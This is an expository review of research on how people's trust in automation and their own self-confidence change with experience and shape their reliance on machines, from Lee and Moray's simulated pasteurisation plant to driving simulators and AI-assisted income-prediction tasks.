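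The order in which people see good and bad performance matters over longer periods too. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, changed a machine's reliability over 300 trials. Their 98 participants judged whether an image, shown for 1.2 seconds, was mostly orange or mostly blue. The machine's recommendations improved from 50% correct to 100% in six steps for one group and deteriorated from 100% to 50% for the other.

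With equal weights and starting counts of 1, the counting model predicts the same final trust for both groups, about 0.75, because both saw 225 right recommendations and 75 wrong ones. Trust should approach this figure from below in the group whose machine got better and from above in the group whose machine got worse. Trust did fall, after a delay, as the machine got worse. But it also fell as the machine got better, and it did not recover even in the last 50 trials, when every recommendation was right.

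The researchers suggest that a machine no better than a coin toss had permanently lost people's trust. In a further experiment with 49 people, the machine's accuracy started at 70% and reached 100% by the fourth block, and this time trust rose before levelling off. But in the opening block, people trusted the 70% machine less than the other group had trusted the 50% one, so a worse first impression can't fully explain the difference.

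Participants also received no feedback. When the machine disagreed with them about a picture that was 51% orange, they could not find out who was wrong, and even a perfect machine would have seemed to make mistakes whenever they misjudged a picture. This may be why trust followed reliability more closely when people had more self-confidence. The counting model has to use what the person believes happened, which can differ from the machine's real record. Participants whose machine improved became more accurate, so they were probably following at least some of its advice while reporting less trust in it.

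### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

The classic evidence from a control task is Lee and Moray's 1992 study, in which participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. They could control each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or automatically, and they rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Over three days they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Yang and colleagues describe the results as a mild rise in trust while the pump was reliable and a large fall after each fault.

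Lee and Moray summarised these changes in a "trust transfer function", an equation that turns a history of faults and performance into a history of trust. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it. With the coefficients multiplied out and rounded, it is

trust now = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.30 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

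Performance runs from 0 to 100. Fault codes run from 1, for a pump about 15% away from its setting, to 4, for a pump about 35% away. "Previous" means the trial before. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding still earlier trials did not improve the fit. Older events can still affect trust, but only through trust carried over from trial to trial, and this effect shrinks by 43% with each trial.

By this equation, the largest fault directly lowers trust by almost 3 points on the trial when it happens. If the pump then works normally, only half a point of that loss remains on the next trial. The fault also reduces the plant's output, which lowers trust further for a few trials. If the fault continues, the direct loss grows from 3 points to 3.5 on the second trial and 3.75 on the third, then levels off at about 4.1. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*,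 likewise reports that the effects of both passing and continuous faults were spread over several trials.

The counting model would predict a much smaller drop in trust when a fault follows a long good run. From starting counts of 1, trust after 25 good trials is 0.96. One failure lowers it to 0.93 with equal weights, or 0.90 if failures count double. To match a loss of 3 points on Lee and Moray's scale, a failure would have to count about 14 times as much as a success. The drone detector was wrong in 10% to 30% of cases, so a single error was not unusual, whereas a pump fault came as a surprise after days of smooth running. Pump faults also varied in size, which Lee and Moray's equation includes and the counting model does not.

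Guo and Yang's model performed better on the drone data, but this does not show that it would work better in a plant or a car. To compare the models fairly on the same data, Guo and Yang also had to limit the older model to the machine's record of successes and failures.

The simulated plant is an imperfect stand-in for driving. Raeth and Reising report a warning from Victor Riley, another automation researcher, that the simulation ran much more slowly than a military flight and involved more separate decisions. Motorway driving is closer in pace to the flight, since a driver may have only a second or two to notice an error and respond. Participants also rated their trust between trials, not while a fault was unfolding.

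### What operators judge when they are new to a machine

According to Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Muir and Moray used a similar pasteurisation plant in a study published in 1996 to test what people base their trust on before they have seen much of a machine's work. They distinguished predictability, how consistently the machine acts in a given situation, from dependability, how far one can rely on the machine as a whole. Faith is the expectation that it will also cope with situations nobody has yet seen it face.

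Muir had expected trust in machines to develop as trust between people was thought to, based first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. The results showed the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of participants' overall trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. The finding became influential, and it would matter for cars, because new owners who trust a car on faith are trusting it in conditions they have not tested.

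Later experiments did not reproduce this finding. Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the study with 12 male students in Japan, then with engineering students, and also tested the idea in a simulated car with partial automation. Dependability was generally the best predictor throughout, although faith became the best predictor among the engineering students once they felt they understood how the plant worked. FORRT, an open-science network, lists one attempt to repeat the original study in its atlas of replications, under the entry *Trust in automation. Part II*, and records it as failed.

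The replications confirmed that trust grows with experience, and that people regain trust lost to a fault when the machine works properly again. The studies disagree only about what trust depends on at each stage. Small samples may explain this, since twelve people are few for deciding which of three similar ratings best predicts a fourth, and the original study had even fewer. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, and participants in the first replication did use the automatic controls more than the original participants had.

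### Takeovers and malfunctions on a simulated motorway

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany looked for the same fall and recovery in automated driving. They put 31 people in a simulated Level 3 car that could overtake by itself, and gave them Tetris to play on a tablet. The simulation paused after each of seven overtakes so that participants could rate their trust on a seven-point scale. For about half of them, the car also malfunctioned midway and then went into a safe mode.

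In the group without a malfunction, mean trust rose from 4.9 before the drive to 5.7 after the seventh manoeuvre. In the group with a malfunction, it fell from 5.7 to 5.1 after the malfunction, but returned to 5.7 after the next successful manoeuvre and reached 6.0 by the seventh. Trust recovered much faster than in the counting model with equal weights, where a failure after 25 successes takes about 26 more successes to make up. Lee and Moray's equation, in which the direct effect of a brief fault mostly disappears within a trial, describes these drivers better.

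Trust also fell when the car requested a takeover, even though such a request means the system has detected that it has reached its limit. The first request lowered mean trust from 5.5 to 5.3, but trust then recovered. It fell again after a second request at the end of the drive and was still down at the final rating. In Warmsley and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the self-assessing classifier more than one with badly timed requests, whereas these drivers were comparing a request with uninterrupted driving.

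The car's malfunction was mild. In the practice drive, the car had signalled the problem, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, so participants had reason to expect a safe outcome. The experiment doesn't show how quickly trust would return if the car had steered towards a lorry without warning.

Even so, in both kinds of task, trust carries over from one event to the next, and a failure usually lowers it by more than the next success raises it. The pasteurisation and driving results also show that trust can recover quickly after an isolated fault, which is hard to detect in experiments with frequent errors.

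The evidence that trust settles is weaker. Trust settled for most of the people who worked with drones, but they used a machine whose reliability stayed constant, and only for about an hour. In the driving simulator, trust was still rising when the malfunction-free group finished its seven manoeuvres. Renata and Lee point out in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that studies which assume trust converges typically last only hours or days, and that over longer periods small disturbances might lead trust to very different end points. Car owners use their systems for years, during which the roads, the weather and sometimes the software change.

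### Failures that are rare or hidden

The two kinds of task differ even more in how many failures a person sees. Suppose a car completes 200 drives without a noticeable problem. With starting counts of 1, the driver's trust under the counting model reaches 201/202, or 0.995.

The record supports much less certainty than that number suggests. If the car fails on a fraction *p* of drives, independently each time, the chance of 200 drives without a failure is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 200 good drives do not rule out a failure rate of 1.5% per drive, or about one failure a month for someone who drives twice a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 drives without a failure, or 41 years at two drives a day.

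Someone who sees a classifier make 10 errors in 50 pictures is also uncertain about its error rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. But they may have noticed that most of the errors involved aeroplanes. The driver has seen no errors, and so has no idea what a failure would look like or in what conditions to expect one.

The result also depends on what the driver counts as one observation. In image classification, each picture is a natural unit, but a drive contains hundreds of bends, junctions and other vehicles. Walker and colleagues' argument about distinct situations implies that counting every bend would make the record far longer but hardly more informative.

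When a failure finally comes, the counting model predicts that trust will barely fall, from 0.995 to 0.990, or to 0.985 if failures count double. The large drops in trust after pump faults, and after severe errors in a military role, suggest that a frightening failure would lower a real driver's trust much more. A driver may therefore trust the car too much for months and then, after one bad experience, trust it too little for a while.

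Training can show people some of the failures they don't meet in ordinary driving. In a second experiment with 47 people, the Ulm researchers told half of them in advance that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and let them experience a malfunction during practice. This preparation did not noticeably lower their trust before a later malfunction. When that malfunction occurred, mean trust fell by less than 0.1 points among the people who had been prepared and by about 0.5 among the others. The difference is promising but uncertain, because each of these groups had only 11 or 12 people and the researchers ran separate statistical tests for each. A smaller fall in trust is also an improvement only if the original trust was justified.

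Preparation does not help people count failures they never notice. Guo and Yang give the example of a home robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment without knowing that the doctor has moved it. The reminder seems correct until the person arrives. Their model assumes that people learn the result of each task immediately, as participants in most picture experiments do. But a car may fail to detect a cyclist who is turning off the road anyway, and the driver will not notice the failure.

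People can trust a machine too much even if they weigh its failures heavily, because they miss some of those failures. Suppose a car makes a potentially dangerous error on 5% of drives, but the driver notices only one in five of these errors. The driver then sees failures on 1% of drives, so trust settles at 0.99, or at 0.98 if failures count double, although the car's real reliability is 0.95. People are also likely to notice fewer errors when they trust the machine more. John Lee found that operators of the pasteurisation plant checked the automation more often when they distrusted it.

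## How people choose between the machine and themselves

People who distrust a machine may still use it if they expect to do worse without it. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that people leave a task to the machine when they trust it more than their own ability, and otherwise do it themselves.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Nobody follows such a rule exactly, so it is more useful as a statement about probability. If *p* is the chance that someone uses the machine on the next occasion, one way to write the rule is

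log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + *s* × *m*

Here *a* is the person's general leaning towards or away from automation, and *b* is how strongly they respond to the difference between trust and self-confidence. The last term represents people's tendency to stay with their current choice, where *m* is 1 if the machine is already on and 0 if it is off. The larger *s* is, the less often people switch.

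Suppose someone rates trust and self-confidence on ten-point scales, with *a* = −0.5, *b* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. When the two ratings are equal, they have a 62% chance of leaving the machine on if it is on, but only a 38% chance of switching it on if it is off. The chance of switching it on reaches 62% when their trust is two points above their self-confidence.

Lee and Moray's evidence came from the simulated pasteurisation plant. In the thesis behind the 1994 paper, John Lee used a time series model, which predicts each trial partly from the trials before it. The model included trust, self-confidence and a personal bias for each operator, and it accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The result held in another experiment with different faults, and the personal biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

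These percentages are high, but they don't isolate the effect of trust and self-confidence. If operators mostly repeat what they did on the last trial, their behavior on that trial predicts what they will do on the next one quite well, even without data on trust.

Patton describes two studies that tested the rule in other tasks, Riley (1995) and de Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003). In the second, participants could use an aid to plan routes. Both studies found that people were less likely to use automation when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in it, but that their actual ability mattered much less. Riley found no correlation between use and how accurate people were by hand, and in the route planning experiment, poor planners were no more likely to use the aid than good ones. People seem to act on how good they think they are, which leads to sensible choices only if they are roughly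 right.

Subtracting self-confidence from trust gives the same score to someone with a lot of both as to someone with little of either, even though the second person sees no good option. Lee and See cite a driving study in which low trust in automated hazard signs, combined with low self-confidence, increased drivers' workload. They also note that operators sometimes deliberately choose the option they trust less, accepting worse results for a while to learn how a machine behaves.

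Trust and self-confidence probably affect each other too. Yang and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat them as independent, because self-confidence is closely related to ability.

### Following advice and switching on an aid

Most research on reliance uses aids that are always present, like the labels in the image experiments. In those studies, people rely on an aid more when it is more reliable and when the task is harder. Patton noticed that these effects were weak or inconsistent in the few studies where people could switch automation on and off.

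Riley found that task difficulty did not affect people's use of automation. Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995) found the same, but with only ten participants. Chavaillaz, Wastell and Sauer (2016) found that reliability had no effect on the level of automation people chose, whereas de Vries and colleagues found that people used a more reliable route planner more often.

One possible reason is that switching takes effort. According to Patton, people with several levels of automation to choose from tend to pick one and stay with it. In Harris and colleagues' experiment, participants with seven hours of training changed levels more often than beginners.

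The two decisions also differ in timing. People can see that a particular picture is hard before they decide whether to accept its label, but they often have to guess how hard the coming work will be when they decide whether to switch on an aid.

### Full trucks and hostile ships

Patton ran three experiments with aids that people could switch on. For the first, Patton recruited 155 undergraduates to do two warehouse tasks side by side. On one half of the screen, a truck filled with packages over 19 to 29 seconds, and participants then had three seconds to dispatch it. On the other half, they matched four-letter barcodes, which were easy to tell apart in some blocks and hard in others. A red alert could signal that the truck was full. It was 86% reliable, with one miss and one false alarm in every 15 trucks.

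At each level of difficulty, participants worked through one block with the alert and one without, then chose whether to have it for a third. Harder barcodes reduced their accuracy on both tasks and raised their workload ratings. But 60% chose the alert at the higher workload and 55% at the lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Their self-confidence hardly changed, so the rule would predict little change in their choices. Because only the barcodes got harder, the experiment can't show what people do when the task the alert helps with gets harder.

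Participants who never chose the alert trusted it less than others did, and the more often people chose it, the lower their self-confidence was. But the rule that people choose automation when they trust it more than themselves did not hold literally. On average, self-confidence was about one point higher than trust on the ten-point scales, yet people chose the alert more than half the time. The two ratings may not be comparable, since trust came from four questions and self-confidence from one. Patton also collected the ratings after the choice block to avoid influencing the choice, so people who had chosen the alert had more experience with it when they rated it.

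The order of the blocks had an effect Patton had not expected. Participants who started with manual work chose the alert 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who started with the alert, although the gap between trust and self-confidence was almost identical in the two groups. Patton suggests that starting manually made the alert's benefit easier to notice.

Inertia would also explain the result. Participants who started manually had just finished a block with the alert when they chose, while the others had just finished a block without it. Both groups may have been inclined to keep what they had. In the equation above, the gap between 51% and 65% corresponds to an *s* of about 0.6. Patton suggests training people without automation first to increase its use, but this might not work if inertia is the cause.

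The next experiment made the automated task itself harder. Fifty-one people recruited online steered a ship around a screen and tried to work out which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships was hunting or shadowing theirs. An aid outlined suspicious ships in yellow or red and raised accuracy from 26% to 43%. When participants could choose on each trial whether to switch it on, they used it on 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% with 20. That difference was statistically significant, but the trend across all four levels was not.

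A weak response was reasonable because people had about as much to gain from the aid with twenty ships as with five. More ships made the task harder for the aid too, and it marked the hostile ship in 89% of trials with five ships but only 62% with twenty. It improved people's accuracy by 18 percentage points with five ships and 19 with twenty. People used the aid slightly more as the difference between their trust in it and their self-confidence increased, but the correlation (0.27) was not statistically significant.

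For the last experiment, Patton recruited 90 people to do the same task with 2, 15 or 28 ships. Some saw 2 ships before 15, which Patton hoped would make 15 seem harder, and the others saw 28 first. Both groups found 15 ships about equally difficult, but the number of ships had a large effect on how much people used the automation.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
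| Trust minus self-confidence (five-point scales) | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Use of the aid when people had the choice | 45% | 78% | 83% |

These averages fit the rule closely. With *a* = 0, *b* = 1.4 and no inertia, the equation gives 46%, 80% and 84%. Most of the change came from self-confidence, which fell from 3.3 with two ships to below 2.5 with more, while trust rose only from 3.2 to 3.5.

Three averages are easy to fit, but individuals were much less predictable. Across people, the difference between trust and self-confidence explained only about 10% of the variance in use, and self-confidence alone explained nearly as much. When Patton included the number of ships in a statistical model, the number of ships and self-confidence predicted use, but trust no longer did. Lee's much higher percentages are not directly comparable, because they include variance explained by each operator's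 personal bias and earlier behaviour.

In Patton's later experiments, people switched automation on more often when the automated task became much harder, just as they rely more on an aid that is always present. This weakens the contrast between switchable and permanent aids that prompted the experiments. None of the experiments compared the two kinds of aid in the same task, so differences between the older studies could also come from their tasks.

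### Machines that advise and machines that act

All of Patton's aids gave advice. Participants still had to dispatch the truck or name the hostile ship themselves, so switching on the aid did not mean handing over control. Driver assistance differs from an image classifier because the driver can switch it on and off and because it steers the car. Patton's experiments are relevant only to the choice to switch an aid on or off.

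Handing over control also frees people to do something else. Patton points out that drivers may turn on a self-driving system so they can eat breakfast on the way to work, even if they are sure they could drive safely. Comparing their trust in the system with their self-confidence would not predict this choice, because they aren't asking who would drive better.

A flight simulation offers some evidence that people's use of automation depends on the kind of task, even when they turn it on the same way. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, asked 17 military aviators to do four subtasks at once, with automation available for each. The automation was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. The aviators were more likely to turn it on unprompted for tracking and managing resources, which both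 need continual adjustment. They were also more likely to follow a prompt to use it when their workload was high. How much they said they trusted the automation did not predict their use of it.

Using the automation for an extra 10% of the time was associated with a task score about one point higher, but not with lower workload ratings from the aviators. The study had only seventeen participants, and the subtasks differed in other ways besides how continuous they were. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people decide whether to rely on automation for steering in the same way as they do for an alert.

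### A new choice for every question

The clearest support for the rule comes from a task in which people make a new choice on every item. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment in which 240 people were asked to check sentences for grammatical errors, plan one-day trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten items of each kind. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let an AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the trips and 90% of the picture questions.

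In a statistical model that included both ratings, a ten-point rise in belief in the AI multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.21, and a ten-point rise in self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.86. If only the difference between the ratings matters, raising both by ten points should leave the odds unchanged. The model estimates that it would multiply them by about 1.04 (1.21 × 0.86), a difference from 1 that could easily be chance.

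Self-confidence had a weaker effect when the researchers left belief in the AI out of the model. This suggests that people who were confident in themselves also tended to expect more of the AI, which supports Yang and colleagues' point that self-confidence and belief in the AI are not independent.

People based their ratings of the AI partly on unrelated tasks. If someone's rating was ten points higher at the end of one task, their first rating in the next task was about three points higher, even though skill at planning trips is no evidence of skill at grammar. Within each task, people changed their ratings only about half as much as the evidence justified. If drivers do the same, someone whose car parks itself well may be too ready to let it drive on the motorway.

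The experiment may make people look more calculating than they usually are. Participants rated the AI and themselves just before each new choice, which encouraged them to compare the two. When they chose to work alone, they still saw the AI's answer after giving their own, so they kept learning about it, whereas a driver who switched off a car's automation would not.

### Changing one's mind during a drive

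A driver's choice lasts until the driver changes it, and conditions can change in the meantime. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, named trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether operators switch automation on. They warned that these factors interact and that people differ so much that use is hard to predict. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, built a driving model from the same three factors and fitted it separately to each driver to account for individual differences.

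The model updates a driver's trust once a second:

trust next = *h* × trust now + *g* × *d* + *c*

The variable *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The number *h* sets how much trust carries over from one second to the next, *g* is the effect of the construction zone, and *c* is a steady drift. Perceived risk and workload follow equations of the same form, each with its own values of *h*, *g* and *c*.

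The last three of the model's 12 parameters are thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold, or if perceived risk is below its threshold. Any one of these conditions is enough. A construction zone can therefore favour manual driving by lowering trust and raising perceived risk, but also favour the automation by raising workload.

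Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1, a driver's threshold is 0.70, and *h*, *g* and *c* are 0.98, −0.004 and 0.015. On an ordinary road, trust settles at 0.75, so the automation stays on. In a construction zone, trust falls towards 0.55 and drops below the threshold after about 15 seconds. If neither risk nor workload favours the automation, the driver then takes over. If the zone lasts 30 seconds, trust falls to 0.66 by the end and takes another 30 seconds to return to 0.70, so the driver keeps steering until then.

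Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to data from 16 people who drove a simulated car through a city. They described the car as Level 3 but told participants to pay attention and always be ready to take over, which is closer to the driver's job at Level 2. Participants could switch the automation on and off as they liked, and rated their trust, workload and the risk of an accident at red lights and stop signs.

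The automation never made a mistake, although participants didn't know this in advance. Trust still tended to fall in construction zones, while perceived risk and workload rose. The models of trust in the previous section can't produce this fall because they rely on a machine's successes and failures. Trust generally changed more slowly than perceived risk. Changes in trust, perceived risk or both accounted for most of the switching that the model captured. Workload contributed for only one driver, perhaps because participants had nothing to do besides drive or watch the car.

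For 13 of the 16 drivers, the model was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on. This is limited evidence for the model, because drivers who rarely switch the automation on or off are easy to predict. For two drivers, the model was right 100% of the time without trust, risk or workload ever crossing a threshold. This is possible only if those drivers never switched, so guessing that nothing would change would have been just as accurate for them.

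Predicting behaviour that the model has not been fitted to is a harder test. For the seven drivers whose ratings and choices the model matched well, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted it to the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second half. Its predictions were right more than 80% of the time for four drivers, including one for whom it predicted all three takeovers, and 67%, 41% and 36% of the time for the other three.

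Some of these misses may come from the model's assumptions. It has no inertia term, so only slow changes in the driver's trust, perceived risk and workload can delay a switch. It also assumes that trust changes in the same way whether the car or the driver is steering.

The model also leaves out self-confidence. It gives each driver a fixed trust threshold instead, which is equivalent to comparing trust with a self-confidence that never changes. But self-confidence fell sharply in Patton's last experiment when more ships appeared, and roadworks might have the same effect on a driver. The trust needed to leave the car in control would then fall along with trust itself, and the driver might not take over.

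## What happens when people do not know how good they are

Whether a driver should rely on the car depends on both the car's chance of success and the driver's own. A mistake about either can put the wrong one in control, so a driver who judges the car perfectly can still rely on it too much or too little by misjudging their own ability.

Suppose a person and a machine share 100 cases. The machine is right 95% of the time on 70 of them and 45% of the time on the other 30. The person is right 70% of the time on all 100. The person knows exactly how likely the machine is to be right on each case, so their trust in it is perfectly calibrated, and they take a case whenever they think they are more likely than the machine to get it right.

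| What the person believes about their own chance | Cases they take | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, which is correct | The 30 hard ones | 66.5 + 21 = 87.5 |
| More than 95% (overconfident) | All 100 | 70 |
| Less than 45% (underconfident) | None | 66.5 + 13.5 = 80 |

Overconfidence costs this person 17.5 successes and underconfidence costs 7.5, although they have made no mistake about the machine.

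Smaller errors do no harm in this example, because someone who is right 70% of the time but believes they are right 90% of the time still takes only the hard cases. Misjudging one's ability matters only when it changes who does the task. For example, if the machine were right 80% of the time on some cases, the same person would wrongly take those too.

### When time is running out

In the example, the person has the same chance of success in every case. In driving, that chance falls as the person has less time to act. The next table applies this to the 30 hard cases, with the machine still right 45% of the time. The times and the person's chances are invented for illustration.

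| Time left to act | Person's chance of success | Total if the person takes the hard cases | Total if the machine keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 70% | 87.5 | 80 |
| 4 seconds | 60% | 84.5 | 80 |
| 2 seconds | 40% | 78.5 | 80 |
| 1 second | 20% | 72.5 | 80 |

The person should take over only while their chance of success is above 45%. Someone who correctly believes they succeed 70% of the time with eight seconds to act is badly overconfident if they still believe it with one second left, because their estimate was for a situation with more time.

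One response is to let the machine make the decision when a person has too little time to make it. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied automation that can change its own level of control and make time-critical decisions. They thought such automation was necessary for safety, but they found it far from obvious that people would accept it. Someone who still believes they have a 70% chance of success would think they were a better driver than the machine overruling them.

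### Estimating a person's chance of being right

Decision tasks make it easy to check people's confidence against their answers. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) asked people to use five facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In a small preliminary study, participants' confidence was statistically unrelated to how often they were right.

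The researchers argue that this makes the machine's confidence an incomplete guide, because a low score encourages people to reject the machine's answer even when their own is more likely to be wrong. They therefore tried to estimate each person's chance of being right in each case without relying on the person's self-assessment.

Participants first made 20 predictions alone. A program turned these into a set of if-then rules describing how the person seemed to decide, and the person corrected the rules. For each new case, the program found the ten most similar cases with known answers and checked what the person's rules would have predicted. The estimate was the average, over those ten cases, of

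*w* × (1 if the rules were right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5, where *w* = 2 / (2 + *d*)

Here *d* measures how much the old case differs from the new one. An identical case has a *w* of 1 and counts fully. At a distance of 2, *w* is 0.5, so a correct prediction contributes 0.75. A very different case contributes about 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

In a test with 30 people, the estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with participants' actual accuracy. When either the person or the AI was right, but not both, comparing their estimated chances of being right identified the correct one in 76% of cases. Trusting the AI whenever its confidence was above 70% did so in 67%.

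The main experiment compared three ways of using the estimates with two simpler arrangements. It had 289 participants and an AI that was right 70% of the time.

| What participants had | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer, its chance of being right and the person's | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer, but only after their own if their chance was higher | 76.7% |
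| The AI's answer and an explanation, or only the explanation if their chance was higher | 75.4% |

People who saw only the AI's confidence did no better than people working without help. People did better with all three methods that used an estimate of the person's chance of being right, but only the method that made them answer first was clearly better than showing the AI's confidence. They improved mainly because they followed the AI's wrong advice less often.

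Some of this may have little to do with ability, because two of the three versions made people think for themselves before they saw the AI's answer, or without seeing it at all. That could reduce copying even if the estimates were inaccurate. An experiment that delayed the AI's answer in randomly chosen cases would separate the two effects.

Telling people how good they are also has limits. Of the 59 participants who saw both chances on the screen, 14 doubted that a program could estimate their ability and 15 ignored the figures. A driver who receives a low score from a car might also doubt or ignore it.

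### How much people's own confidence matters

People follow their confidence even if it is a poor guide. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) gave 112 people a similar salary task with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They chose cases to cover every combination of high or low expected participant confidence and high or low AI confidence. Participants predicted the salary, rated their confidence, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer and then rated how much they had relied on the AI.

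Participants rated their reliance on the AI 7.8% lower when they were confident than when they were unsure. The AI's confidence had a smaller effect, raising these ratings by 2.4%. The ratings are self-reported, and people may not know what changed their minds.

The AI's advice improved people's accuracy mostly when they were unsure and the AI was sure. It made almost no difference when they were sure and the AI was not. When both were sure, accuracy fell slightly, though the drop was statistically significant only among people who also saw explanations of the AI's predictions.

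A confidence display can therefore do little for someone who is sure of a wrong answer. With alarm systems, operators often rely on the alarm so little that the two together detect problems less well than the alarm would alone. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, raise the possibility that overconfidence is part of the reason here too.

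### Teaching people how good they are

If wrong self-confidence leads to bad choices, correcting it should help. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are You Really Sure?*, in three experiments with the income task. To measure errors in self-confidence, they grouped each person's answers by stated confidence, calculated the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. For example, someone might get seven out of ten answers right at 90% confidence and six out of ten right at 60%. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the average error is 10 points.

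In the first experiment, with 94 people, those with larger errors in self-confidence also tended to rely on the AI less appropriately. These errors correlated with both under-reliance (0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). But the researchers counted a wrong final answer as under-reliance when the AI was right and as over-reliance when the AI was wrong, so someone who was bad at the task would score poorly on both measures. That person would probably also have a large confidence error, because stated confidence could not go below 50%.

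The second experiment left out the AI and compared ways to make people's self-confidence more accurate, with 241 participants. Some had to explain why their prediction might be wrong before rating their confidence. Others bet coins on their answers. A third group first practised on 20 cases, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low. Explaining and practising reduced errors in self-confidence, but betting did not.

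People who received no help had the least accurate self-confidence, but apparently did not realise it. They rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than the explaining and practising groups rated theirs.

In the last experiment, 117 people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and about half had the practice session first. Practice reduced under-reliance and raised final accuracy above the AI's own. It did not significantly reduce over-reliance, or improve accuracy in cases where people had initially disagreed with the AI.

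The last result weakens the case that better self-knowledge caused the gain. Practising on twenty cases with the right answers also trains people to predict incomes, and those who had practised were more accurate (78%) before they saw any advice. That greater accuracy would reduce their errors under both good and bad advice, even if they used the AI no more wisely.

Practice did change reliance in one way, by making people who disagreed with the AI more likely to go with whichever of the two was more confident. This is sensible on average, but it led to more errors when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right. Accurate self-confidence is therefore most useful when the machine's confidence is also accurate.

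*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) proposes changing people's self-confidence to reduce both over- and under-reliance. In the example with 100 cases, the change would not have to be very precise. An overconfident person would only have to lower their estimate from above 95% to anything between 45% and 95%.

### Overestimators and underestimators

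*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate how well they do it. One explanation is that they also lack the skill to notice their mistakes. The 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. After six questions, they estimated how many of their final answers were right. The AI was right on four of the six.

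| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it exactly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |

People who overestimated their own performance would have scored 67% by copying the AI every time. He et al. conclude that an illusion of competence led these people to reject good advice.

The causation could also run in the other direction. Participants estimated their scores after receiving the advice, and those who ignored a mostly correct AI tended to score lower. If their estimates were no lower than other people's, their lower scores made them count as overestimators. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure self-assessment on separate questions before giving any advice.

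Luck also affects whether a person is classified as an overestimator or an underestimator. Someone with an even chance on every question gets one or none right in about 11% of batches of six, and five or six right in another 11%. If they always estimate their score as three, they will look like an overestimator in the unlucky batches and an underestimator in the lucky ones.

In the second part of the experiment, half the participants took a tutorial of four questions with explanations of the right answers. Among those who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates then fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated their score, which could be due to chance, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated it. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial gave the underestimators the illusion that they were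 better than the AI.

But people selected for an unusually good or bad batch tend to score closer to average on the next one, with or without a tutorial. Comparing them with participants who had no tutorial avoids this problem, and in that comparison the tutorial had no significant effect on final performance. It's therefore unclear whether the tutorial helped overestimators or hurt underestimators.

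### Trust and self-confidence in a steering game

The experiments so far used separate questions with known answers. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) studied a simple control task instead. Its 340 participants played ten games in which they used a mouse to steer a penguin across the screen past six obstacles as quickly as they could. Before each game they chose whether to switch on an assistant, and afterwards they rated their trust in it and their self-confidence from 0 to 100.

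The assistant only multiplied the player's mouse input by a number between 0.7 and 1.5, which stayed the same for five games and then changed. Players never saw this number. A number below 1 helped players who steered too sharply but could hinder those who already steered well. Players therefore had to know something about their own steering to know whether the assistant would help.

Williams and colleagues fitted a model in which a player's trust and self-confidence are each either high or low. The researchers cannot observe these states directly and infer them from the player's choices and self-confidence ratings. The model gives these chances that a player switches the assistant on:

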